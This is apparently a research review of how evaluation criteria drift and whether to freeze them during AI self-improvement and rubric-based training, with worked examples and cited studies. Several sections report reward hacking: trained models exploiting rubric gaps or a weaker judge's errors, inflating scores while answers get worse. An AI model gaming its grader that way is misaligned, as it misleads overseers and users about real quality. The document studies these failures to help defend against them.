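The EvalAssist study mainly measured agreement and satisfaction. Agreement is especially hard to interpret because people can reach it without improving the criterion. In sessions where participants judged outputs one at a time, 37% of the changes made a definition more specific, but 18% replaced the judge with a different model. People also sometimes changed their own judgements. Someone who keeps switching judges until one agrees with them may have learned nothing about what they want.

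None of these studies asked people later whether they still endorsed their criteria. A better test would have people write criteria with one of two interfaces, then return after a week to grade new outputs from a different model. The better interface would be the one whose criteria needed fewer changes and matched more of the new grades.

### How to avoid steering the grader

An interface can influence people through the criteria it suggests and the outputs it shows. If the same model wrote both, they can reinforce each other. For example, a model that tends to end every answer with a list of recommendations may propose "ends with recommendations" as a criterion, and its outputs will then make that criterion seem normal.

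A narrow sample can also make criteria too specific. One EvalAssist participant began with the criterion that a party email should be inclusive, then added that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". The addition may have helped the judge with the emails on the screen, but it wouldn't suit an email about a summer picnic. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people more varied contexts to prevent this.

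The simplest remedy is to have people write a first list of criteria before they see any outputs. Researchers have collected such lists, for example in the study of dietitians and mathematics teachers, but haven't tested whether people who write one are harder to steer. It also makes sense to hold back a model's suggestions until the person has finished their own list, and to label the suggestions so they stay easy to identify, though nobody in these studies tested that either.

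Showing people outputs from several models should make them less likely to mistake one model's style for a requirement. The party emails in the EvalAssist study came from four models, but the researchers didn't compare them with emails from a single model. The benefit is plausible but hasn't been measured.

Testing a rubric on new material has better support, because Yoshida and colleagues checked their rubrics this way. Park's study supports asking other people for their views, although it measured how well practitioners could explore and refine their labels, not how much the tool influenced them.

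Researchers could easily test for steering directly by giving two groups the same outputs but different sets of reasonable suggested criteria, then comparing the groups' final lists. If each group mostly kept the criteria it had received, the suggestions would have determined much of what was on the lists.

### A worked session

Suppose a human resources manager wants a language model to write an email inviting staff to the company's December party. The task comes from the EvalAssist study, but the rest of this example is invented. The manager writes three criteria, saves a copy, and then reads 12 emails, four each from models A, B and C. The interface shuffles the emails and hides which model wrote each one. She gives each email an overall grade, marks any criteria it fails to meet, and writes a short reason when something bothers her.

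| Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the date, time and place | Email 11 has no date | No change |
| Is inclusive of all cultures | Email 2 names no holiday and seems fine. Email 4 mentions only Christmas and seems wrong | Doesn't assume that everyone celebrates the same holiday |
| Has no more than 200 words | Email 5 has 230 words and reads well | Has no more than 250 words |
| – | Email 6 tells everyone to bring a gift, with no price limit | Any gift exchange is optional and has a $20 limit |

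The second criterion changes because the manager finds out what she meant by "inclusive". She had no view on whether an email should list several holidays or none until she saw both kinds. The new wording allows either.

She is more careful about changing the word limit. She might want to relax it only because she has got used to long emails, so she looks for a reason that doesn't depend on the batch. She finds that the company's email template has room for 250 words, and her original limit of 200 was a guess.

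The gift criterion is new. One EvalAssist participant had a similar concern about cost and wanted to limit gifts to $40. When the manager adds the criterion, the interface lists the earlier emails that mention gifts. Email 1 makes the exchange optional and sets a $20 limit, so it still passes. Email 3, which she had passed, asks everyone to bring something, so she changes it to a fail.

She also considers requiring emails to mention several holidays, because she has come to like the ones that do. The interface now shows that model A wrote all of those emails. She leaves this criterion out because she had passed email 2, which has no list of holidays, without feeling that it needed one.

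Under her first list, emails 4, 5, 9 and 11 fail. Under the final list, emails 5 and 9 pass because of the higher word limit, while 3 and 6 fail because of the gifts. Eight of the 12 emails pass under each list, but the best model changes.

| Model | Emails | Pass under first list | Pass under final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 7, 9 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 10 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
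| C | 4, 8, 11, 12 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

A company would have picked model B using the first list but would pick model A using the final one, and the overall pass rate doesn't show this change.

A week later, the manager writes her criteria again from memory and compares them with the final list. She then grades six emails from a fourth model. If none of them makes her change the list, that is encouraging but weak evidence that she has finished. At 95% confidence, up to 39% of that model's emails could still contain something that would make her revise it.

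## What is gained and lost by freezing the criteria before a self-improvement run?

Suppose a company is choosing between two systems that extract entities from tweets, the task in the EvalGen study. Its graders read 100 outputs from each system and count how many entities are proper nouns. The figures are invented.

| Proper nouns in the output | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 40 |
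| Most | 0 | 55 |
| Few or none | 30 | 5 |
| Outputs that pass under "all" | 70 | 40 |
| Outputs that pass under "most" | 70 | 95 |

If every entity has to be a proper noun, A wins by 70 to 40. If the graders relax the criterion to "most", as two of the EvalGen developers wanted to, B wins by 95 to 70. A company that had frozen the criterion at "all" would end up with A, which its own graders now think is worse.

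Relaxing a criterion doesn't always change the winner. Let S be the number of a system's outputs that pass under the old criterion, and d the number that pass only under the new one. B overtakes A if:

d_B − d_A > S_A − S_B

In the example, 55 − 0 is more than 70 − 40. If both systems had produced 20 outputs with mostly proper nouns, both scores would have risen by 20 and A would have stayed ahead. A change of mind therefore matters most when the systems differ in the feature people are reconsidering.

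The company would also need to know why its graders now prefer "most". If they were tired, or had got used to B's outputs, that would be a poor reason to switch.

### How optimisation makes a flawed criterion worse

When a company chooses between two finished systems, the worst outcome is that it picks the poorer one. A self-improvement run also creates new outputs, and the criterion influences them. Under "all", B's near misses get no credit, because an output with two proper nouns out of three scores no better than one with none. The run may instead favour a version that lists one safe name per tweet, or even an empty list, which contains no entity that breaks the rule. Someone who has never seen an empty answer probably won't have written a criterion against it.

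Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions, each with its own fixed rubric. Three stronger models then compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

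Without the rubrics, the judges rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% went to criteria about being correct or leaving things out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could go wrong. However, Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by training on rubrics with a different balance.

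*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar reversal. Training on fixed medical rubrics raised a model's score on rubrics of the same kind from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

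Nobody changed their criteria in either experiment, and language models did all the grading, so these results are not direct evidence about criteria drift. They show that optimisation can exploit a gap in a frozen rubric. People who freeze their criteria before reading any outputs will leave more of these gaps.

Anyone freezing a target function also has to get the scoring rule right, not just the list of criteria. The medical rubrics used a weighted sum, so an answer could miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy extras. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria and giving credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it.

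Training optimizes a model for the judge as well as the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weaker LLM judge and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger one. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising and reached 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Both judges applied the same criteria to the same answers, so the model had probably learned to exploit the weaker judge's mistakes.

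Yang and colleagues reduced the damage without rewriting any criteria. At each step they left out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric, so that the same trick would not earn a reward every time. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. This method can't supply criteria that nobody has written, but others try to do so by adding criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports that this approach gained up to eight percentage points over fixed, human-written rubrics.

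The early rise in the stronger judge's score supports freezing, since the model improved for the first 240 steps. A short run against frozen criteria may lose little. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the score being optimised can keep rising long after the outputs have started to get worse.

### A two-wave study of scientists

A more direct test would freeze people's standards, tune a system to those standards, and then go back to the same people. Zhang, Wang and Chen did this in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, published in November 2025. They recruited 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Of these, 21 were faculty members and the rest were postdoctoral fellows, graduate students or research staff.

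Each of the 63 scientists graded seven research ideas in each of two waves, usually a few weeks apart. A language model had written six of the ideas. The seventh was a control that summarised a published paper close to the scientist's own field. It appeared in both waves, and the scientists did not know that it would be repeated. They scored every idea on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10, which makes 7,938 ratings in total.

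The AI ideas came from a pool of 100 for each scientist. In wave 1, an LLM judge chose the top six using weights the researchers had set themselves. The researchers then adjusted the judge to match the human ratings from wave 1, and the adjusted judge chose six ideas from the same pool for wave 2. Its criteria were therefore fixed to human opinion as it stood in wave 1.

The table compares the judge's first weights with the scientists'. The scientists' weights show how many points an idea's overall score rose for each standard deviation increase on that dimension. The last column shows how closely people's two grades of the control agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

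| Dimension | Judge's first weight | Scientists' weight | Agreement between waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Clarity | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Implicational explicitness (how clearly the idea links actions to results) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Effectiveness | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Originality | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Implementability | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Acceptability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
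| Paradigm relatedness (how far the idea departs from established thinking) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A quarter of the first judge's weight was on paradigm relatedness, which hardly affected the scientists' overall scores, so tuning could help a lot. But the three dimensions that mattered most to the scientists were also the ones they graded least consistently, so a target function weighted by their priorities would depend most on its least reliable measurements.

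The overall scores were only moderately repeatable. Their test–retest reliability, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the control the same score twice. A change in one person's score would have to exceed 4.4 points out of 10 to be clearly larger than ordinary inconsistency.

The weights did not change significantly between waves. Any change was probably in how generous people were, which would be a leniency shift, not criteria drift. The study could hardly have found new criteria, because the researchers had fixed the eight dimensions in advance. A leniency shift still makes it hard to compare scores from different months.

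### Did the gains really disappear?

On average, the AI ideas in wave 2 scored 0.29 points higher than those in wave 1. Someone who looked only at those scores would conclude that tuning had worked. But the control, which had not changed, rose by 0.44 points over the same period. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas:

0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

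The exact figure is −0.156. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from tuning to a snapshot were "transient rather than persistent", but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds.

The control may not have risen at all. Its rise of 0.44 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01 (p = 0.121), so chance could easily explain it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with various rules for removing outliers, the rise was always positive, between 0.31 and 0.48 points, but the p-values ranged from 0.036 to 0.226.

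The corrected change is the difference between two uncertain numbers, so it is uncertain too. Its confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which is consistent with either a fairly large loss or a useful gain. Judging by the width of that interval, the study had only about a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true gain was 0.29 points. The true gain would have had to be nearly 0.9 points for that chance to reach 80%.

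The subtraction also assumes that people's grades drifted as much for AI ideas as for the human-written control, which scored much higher. A separate group of 24 people graded the same seven ideas in both waves, and their scores rose by only 0.13 points on average, which was not significant. This is one sign that grades for AI ideas drifted less than grades for the control.

The other sign comes from ideas that happened to appear twice. On average, 2.78 of each person's six AI ideas were in both waves, and the other 3.22 were new. The new ideas scored 0.57 points higher than the ones they replaced. If all six together rose by 0.29 points, the repeated ideas must have changed by roughly:

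(6 × 0.29 − 3.22 × 0.57) ÷ 2.78 = −0.03

This is only an estimate, because the number of repeats varied by person. But if scores for unchanged AI ideas stayed level, subtracting 0.44 overcorrects, and some of the 0.57-point rise may be a real improvement.

The most serious gap is that nobody in wave 2 graded new ideas chosen by the original, untuned judge, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of tuning from everything else that changed between waves. Nor did anyone grade the newly chosen ideas by the standards of wave 1. Calling a gain transient requires evidence that it existed, and the data also fit a system that never improved or one that improved a little and stayed better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future study should include ideas from an untuned system and from one deliberately tuned the wrong way.

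The study is a good argument for repeated controls, because without one the 0.29-point rise would have looked like progress. It does not show that freezing people's standards eliminated the system's gains.

### Keeping results comparable

During a self-improvement run, comparing each new version with the last makes sense only if both scores mean the same thing.

Suppose the company with the entity extractors starts with B. Under the "all" criterion, A scores 70 and B scores 40, so the company switches to A and records a gain of 30 points. Its graders then relax the criterion to "most", under which B scores 95 and A scores 70. The company switches back to B and records another 25 points, for a total recorded gain of 55 points, even though it is using the same system it started with.

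Freezing the criterion prevents this kind of circle. The company may still settle on the wrong system, but its records will show how each version did against a known standard. If people later decide that the standard was wrong, they can regrade saved outputs from the old versions and see how much the mistake affected the results. If the criterion had changed at every step and nobody had kept a record, they would not know which scores to compare.

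### Moving the goal to suit the result

Freezing the criteria also protects against dishonesty and wishful thinking. Once the team that built system B has seen the scores, it has a reason to argue for "most". The team may be right, and it may sincerely believe that it would have said the same if the result had gone the other way, but nobody can check whether it would have.

Clinical trials have the same problem. Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as the number of deaths within a year. Publishing different outcomes from the registered ones is called outcome switching. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. Researchers added 365 outcomes to the published reports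 without saying they were new, and properly declared only about 14% of all the outcomes they added.

The choice of outcome can determine what a trial appears to find. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large difference between the groups, to 0.94, almost no difference. The paper also cites a study of 389 trials, a third of which had changed a registered primary outcome. Those trials tended to report larger effects.

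*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers trials in gastroenterology and hepatology, reports a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials. The most common was measuring the outcome at a different time from the one registered. Researchers can have good reasons for changing the time, but doing so also lets them pick the time that gives the most favorable result. A developer can likewise report whichever version of a system happened to score best.

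The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected to the COMPare project's approach. They pointed out that outcomes chosen in advance can be poor or wrong, and wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship." Their objection is very close to the argument from criteria drift.

Goldacre and colleagues replied that the rules already allow for this. CONSORT, the main standard for reporting trials, lets researchers change an outcome if they declare the change and give a reason. The COMPare team itself added two outcomes at the end of its study and said so. Under the current version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, researchers should report important changes made after a trial begins, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses.

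Declaring changes is a sensible compromise between never revising a criterion and revising it in secret, but a rule that requires it still has to be enforced. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers, yet they published only 23 of the 58 correction letters that the COMPare team sent. Enforcement is easier for a company than for a journal, because software can lock the criteria and keep a dated record of every edit. The company can also ask graders to revise a criterion before they know which system would benefit.

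Sticking to a badly chosen criterion for the sake of honesty does more harm in a self-improvement run than in a clinical trial. A badly chosen outcome measure in a trial gives a misleading picture of the drug but doesn't change the drug. A self-improvement run keeps whatever scores well, so a bad criterion changes the system itself.

### Do rankings survive a change of judgement?

Freezing the criteria would matter less if systems ranked in roughly the same order whoever graded them. Researchers have long studied this question in web and document search. They compare search systems using test collections, which contain queries, documents, and people's judgements of which documents are relevant to which query. They reuse these judgements for years.

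In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight academics rejudge documents for a popular 2019 test collection. The new judges often disagreed with the original ones. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one new judge imagined a worried sibling who wanted to know what to expect. Another, who imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms, rejected nearly every document.

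The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. With the new judgements, tau was about 0.88, so only about 6% of pairs of systems switched order. People disagreed about individual documents, but their disagreements mostly affected all the systems alike. In the entity extractor example, this corresponds to d_A and d_B usually being similar.

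The exceptions are more relevant to self-improvement. Systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank the most and often dropped. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted some systems to the opinions of its original judges. The best systems also nearly matched the new human judges, scoring between 0.78 and 0.80 out of 1 on the original judgements, while the new judges, treated as if they were search systems, reached about 0.81. Beyond that point, a higher score may mean only that a system has learned the original judges' tastes, so the researchers conclude that test collections can expire.

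These disagreements were between different people, rather than one person changing their mind. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) studied a case closer to criteria drift, a collection in which one person judged all the documents for a given query in a known order. It ranked 60 systems using only the relevant documents from the first half of each list, then again using those from the second half. Tau between the two rankings was 0.493, meaning about a quarter of the pairs of systems changed places. Across 50 random splits of the documents, tau averaged 0.752, meaning about one pair in eight changed places.

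They also found that people were more likely to judge two nearly identical documents differently when the documents were further apart in the judging order. In one collection, such pairs were 455 places apart on average when the judgements differed and 207 when the judgements matched. Careless mistakes should not depend on distance, so this looks like a gradual change in standards.

The drop in tau may overstate the effect, though, because most of the PDF files in the collection came near the end of the order. A system that was good at finding PDFs would do better on the later half even if nobody's standards had changed. Sanderson and colleagues allowed for file type in one of their other tests, but they don't mention doing so when comparing the rankings.

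Search research therefore gives some support to freezing the criteria. If two systems clearly differ in quality, and nobody has tuned them to the judgements, the better one usually stays ahead when the judgements change. A self-improvement run seems less likely to meet these conditions, because it compares versions that are often nearly equal and optimises all of them against the same frozen standard.

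### Testing the criteria before freezing them

People can avoid some of the losses from freezing by looking for gaps in their criteria before the run begins. One easy way is to edit some existing outputs, by hand or with a model, and see how the score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference. Rewording alone moved the score by about a point, so the last two score changes were too small to matter.

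Anyone who saw those figures would know the rubric was not ready and could then add criteria, change the weights, or make the key advice compulsory. In the researchers' revised rubric, a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points.

Editing outputs only tests for faults that somebody has already thought of. *RubricArmor* (2026) goes further by simulating how a model might exploit a rubric and repairing the rubric before training starts. It argues that most fixed rubrics have no protection against gaming, while rubrics that change during training can respond only to tricks the model has already used.

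People could also do a short pilot run with a copy of the system and grade what it produces. If the company with the entity extractors ran a pilot under "all", it might soon see lists with one safe name or none. Its graders could add a criterion that each list should include the main people and companies in the tweet, and might also decide that "most" was closer to what they wanted. They would then freeze criteria they had tested on the sort of outputs the run was likely to produce.

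A pilot can still end too soon. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's score rose until about step 240 and then fell, so a pilot of 100 steps would have given little warning of the decline.

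## How can the criteria change during a run without making its results incomparable?

A pilot run won't reveal every fault in the criteria, so people may still want to revise them after the main run has begun. One way to keep the scores comparable is to divide the run into stretches, revise the criteria only between stretches, and rescore any outputs a revision affects.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

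*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improvement system that changes its evaluator in this way. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Recent systems use test results instead of proofs. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. In this system, the evaluator adapts along with the agents it grades.

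Each version of the system is a workspace of code. It contains agents that do a task, such as writing scientific papers, evaluators that grade the results, and a "meta-agent" that edits the workspace to produce new versions. The system keeps the old versions and can build on any of them. A run proceeds in five steps:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which grades all the work until the next checkpoint. The stretch between two checkpoints is an epoch.
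2. During the epoch, the meta-agent produces new versions, some with different evaluators. These challengers have no say in which agents do well. The system only tests them on an anchor set, such as papers with known accept or reject decisions.
3. At the checkpoint, the system compares the challengers with the current evaluator on the anchor set. The best one takes over, and a tie leaves the current evaluator in place.
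4. If a challenger wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps other scores, such as the results of software tests, and it keeps the outputs themselves.
5. The next epoch starts with the new evaluator frozen. The system rescores old outputs only when the search returns to the versions that produced them.

The erasing in step 4 prevents the system from mixing two standards. Suppose a lenient evaluator accepted 90 of a writer's first 100 papers, and its stricter successor accepted 3 of the next 10. The combined acceptance rate would be 85%, which matches neither the first evaluator's 90% nor the second's 30%. When Iacob and colleagues switched erasing off, old scores piled up, replacements stopped, and the search kept revisiting the same versions. The reviewers it found were still about as accurate as those from the full method (92.9% against 95.0% on the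 anchor set, with margins of error of about ten points).

The system chooses between evaluators using a cautious estimate of accuracy called best belief. If an evaluator has judged S anchor items correctly and F incorrectly, its best belief is the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), which describes how plausible each possible accuracy is. An evaluator with eight right out of ten has a best belief of 0.53, while one with 70 right out of 100 has 0.62. The system chooses the second despite its lower raw score, because a mediocre evaluator could easily score well on ten items by luck.

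### What can a replacement lose, and what does it cost?

Let Q be an evaluator's accuracy on the whole anchor set, and suppose that every estimate of Q is within η of the true figure. If the evaluator with the highest estimate takes over, then:

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the estimate for the old evaluator is η too low and the estimate for the challenger is η too high. For example, with η = 0.03, an old evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.80 might be estimated at 0.77. A challenger with a true accuracy just above 0.74 could then be estimated at just above 0.77 and win, but the loss in true accuracy can't exceed 0.06.

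If the system tests every candidate on the full anchor set and compares their exact scores, η is zero and each replacement is a real improvement on that set. η can be large when an evaluator has few results, and the system considers evaluators with as few as five. After five results, even a perfect evaluator has a best belief of only 0.61.

Changing the evaluator also costs time, because old scores need replacing. Iacob and colleagues limit this by spacing the checkpoints further and further apart, each coming after ρ times as many evaluations as the one before. If the run has a budget of B evaluations, the total number of scores to redo is at most:

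ρB ÷ (ρ − 1)

With ρ = 2, the limit is 2B. Most runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, so their limit is 24,576. Redoing every earlier score at checkpoints after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192 evaluations would take 16,383 rescorings. Doing this after every evaluation would take about 75 million.

A smaller ρ allows more frequent changes but raises the total amount of grading, to 3B when ρ is 1.5. With doubling, each epoch is as long as the whole run before it. Faults that turn up early can therefore be corrected soon, but a fault that first appears just after the checkpoint at 4,096 will go uncorrected until 8,192.

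### Did changing the evaluator help?

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search that keeps its evaluator fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, the best coding agent from their system solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), against 21 (75.0%) for the fixed-evaluator search, a difference of only two tasks.

Better reviewing is also an unlikely explanation for the difference. Both searches could use the benchmark's own tests, and the new system added an AI code reviewer. The system replaced this reviewer three times before it produced the winning coding agent. Every reviewer in the run except the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search very little information. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also rejected nearly two thirds of the patches that passed,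 and it took over after the system had produced the winning agent.

Another explanation is that the coding agent and the reviewer share code. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected shared parts of the workspace or both roles, so an edit meant to improve the reviewer could also have helped the coding agent.

Paper writing has no equivalent of a software test, so the evaluator matters more. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers by the comparison system's writer and 40.5% of those by the new system's best writer. Finding the best writer took about five times as much computing as the comparison, but another writer reached 38.8% with almost the same amount as the comparison. One of the four reviewers came from the same run as the new writers. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%.

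Those figures show that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but no human expert read the papers. The AI reviewers also disagreed widely, with acceptance rates for the best writer ranging from 5% to 86%.

The clearest evidence for changing the evaluator comes from a run with a fixed reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although only half of the human-written papers in the dataset had been accepted. A reviewer that accepts every paper can't guide further improvement. The fixed reviewer was also less accurate on the anchor set, at 78.2%, than the reviewers from runs that allowed replacement.

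### Changing the diagnosis but not the goal

Some systems avoid most of the rescoring by keeping two sets of criteria, one for judging whether an output is good and another for describing what the system is currently doing wrong.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach in RuHarness, a system that rewrites an agent's harness without changing the model. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let a language model work as an agent. In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and a model summarises the failures and turns recurring ones into criteria. A judge that doesn't know whether a task succeeded then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable.

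A criterion is useful if it separates failures from successes. If the agent violates it in 60% of the failed attempts where it applies and in 10% of the successful ones, the difference is 50 percentage points. RuHarness combines this difference with other measures, such as how many failures the criterion covers, and uses the ten best criteria to decide what to change in the harness. A criterion becomes dormant when the agent stops violating it and becomes active again if the problem comes back.

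In one series of rounds on office tasks, the criteria first required the agent to run the scripts it wrote, later to read the error messages, and then to check that the finished file existed under the right name. Each new criterion addressed a weakness that remained after earlier changes to the harness.

RuHarness measured success with each benchmark's own scoring method throughout the run, so scores from the first and last rounds are directly comparable. It adopted a new harness only if the harness raised the average score on separate validation tasks by more than 0.05. The table shows average scores on held-out tasks from five fields.

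| Method | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 44.2 | 24.5 |
| Best competing method | 49.2 | 32.7 |
| RuHarness | 53.7 | 38.0 |
| RuHarness with its first rubric frozen | 44.4 | – |
| RuHarness without a rubric | 45.8 | – |

Freezing the diagnostic rubric removed almost all of the gain over the unmodified agent. On the office tasks, the frozen criteria covered fewer and fewer of the remaining failures. The frozen rubric also scored 1.4 points lower than using no rubric, but that gap means little because each field had only 36 to 100 test tasks. It is more convincing that the frozen rubric scored over nine points lower than the full method.

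People could divide their own criteria in the same way, letting a model keep updating the list of weaknesses to work on while using a frozen set of human criteria to decide which versions to keep. This would reduce the pressure to edit the frozen set, but it wouldn't help if that set turned out to be wrong.

The tasks can also change during a run. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent harder theorems as it improved, while a program called Lean checked every proof by the same rules. To keep the scores comparable, they reran the best agent on each new set. If it solved 39% of the old set and 32% of the new one, they multiplied all scores on the new set by 0.39 ÷ 0.32, or about 1.22. After 15 rounds, the best agent from this run solved 45.1% of a fixed set of held-out problems, compared with 32.0% for the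 best agent trained on unchanging tasks.

This kind of rescaling doesn't work when the criteria change, because a new criterion can affect one system much more than another. In the earlier entity extractor example, relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" left system A's score at 70 but raised B's from 40 to 95. Rescaling by A's results would leave the new scores unchanged, while rescaling by B's would multiply them by 0.42. Only regrading shows how each system does under the new criterion.

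### What happens when a model rewrites the rubric?

Having a language model revise the rubric at each checkpoint would be convenient. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reports on security weaknesses in 12 invented cloud computing systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. Each rubric was a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report had to pass all of them.

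The researchers started with rubrics they had written by hand, which passed 35 of 36 correct reports. They then asked Claude models to review the rubrics' checks for ambiguity and gaps over four rounds, without showing the models any graded reports.

| Who revised the rubric, and how | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|
| Nobody (starting rubric) | 97.2% |
| Opus, freely, first run | 5.6% |
| Opus, freely, second run | 11.1% |
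| Haiku, freely | 5.6% |
| Sonnet, freely | 63.9% |
| Opus, keeping the same number of checks | 72.2% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging checks | 100% |

Most of the new checks required advice on how to fix the weaknesses, which the task had never asked for, so the rubric had moved towards the models' standard for a good report. Because a report must pass every check, even reasonable-looking additions can make many correct reports fail. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% of correct reports will pass.

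The models also removed checks that had come from human-style grading. Such checks can look like mistakes to a reviewer who hasn't seen the grades. In another experiment, Opus had learned from 36 reports labeled pass or fail to ask whether a report left out any other real weakness. That check caught all the omissions that the author of the original rubric hadn't planned for. When Opus later reviewed the rubric without the labels, it deleted the check in nearly every case, calling it vague in one note. The rubric then caught 25.0% of the unplanned omissions in one run and 8.3% in another.

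Restricting the model to deletions and merges prevented this kind of damage on the security reports. But on a set of human-labelled summaries, the share of correct summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 70.6% under the same restriction, partly because merging produced longer checks that were harder to pass. The drop was only four summaries, so it could be due to chance.

Asgari and colleagues recommend treating changes to a rubric like changes to software, and accepting or rejecting each one separately. If a flawed report fails k checks, each of those checks gets 1/k of the credit for catching it. Checks that reject a correct report split the blame in the same way. The rules block deleting any check that was the only one to catch a flawed report, and adding any check that gets blame. They also protect every check that came from a person or from labelled examples.

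Together, these rules kept nine of ten revised rubrics within five points of their starting quality. A simpler rule, which compared only the overall results on a small set of labelled reports, once accepted a revision that cut the share of correct reports passed on other systems from 95.8% to 70.8%. The revision had changed no verdicts on the labelled set, and an anchor set can protect a rubric only against damage that its items reveal.

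Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, use a rubric to score AI conversations with people who need emotional support. A model can revise the rubric only by adding or dropping dimensions, never by rewording them, so each change is separate and easy to undo. The rubric grew from seven dimensions to 11.

Using an earlier rubric, the researchers had found that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, on a ten-point scale, at knowing when not to give advice. To check whether the finding depended on the rubric, they rescored the original conversations with the new version and changed nothing else. The gap was 2.53 points. Rescoring saved outputs separates a change in the criteria from a change in the system.

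Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings of such conversations agree too little to serve as a reference, and part of their evidence is agreement between AI judges. Agreement between judges shows that they apply a similar standard, but not that anyone wants that standard. In one of Asgari and colleagues' tests, a model wrote trial reports to check a rubric, and a judge agreed with the model's intended verdict on at least 71 of the 72 reports, yet the rubric still failed 94% of correct reports.

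### Fixed words, changing meaning

A criterion can also change while its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give three reasons. As a system improves, "factual accuracy" may have to separate good answers from slightly better ones, when it once separated nonsense from fact. The system may learn to satisfy the words without doing what they were meant to encourage. Or the evaluator may begin to apply the words differently. Shan and Shao suggest scoring a fixed set of reference outputs at the start of the run and again later, then calculating:

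Drift = 1 − correlation between the scores now and the scores at the start

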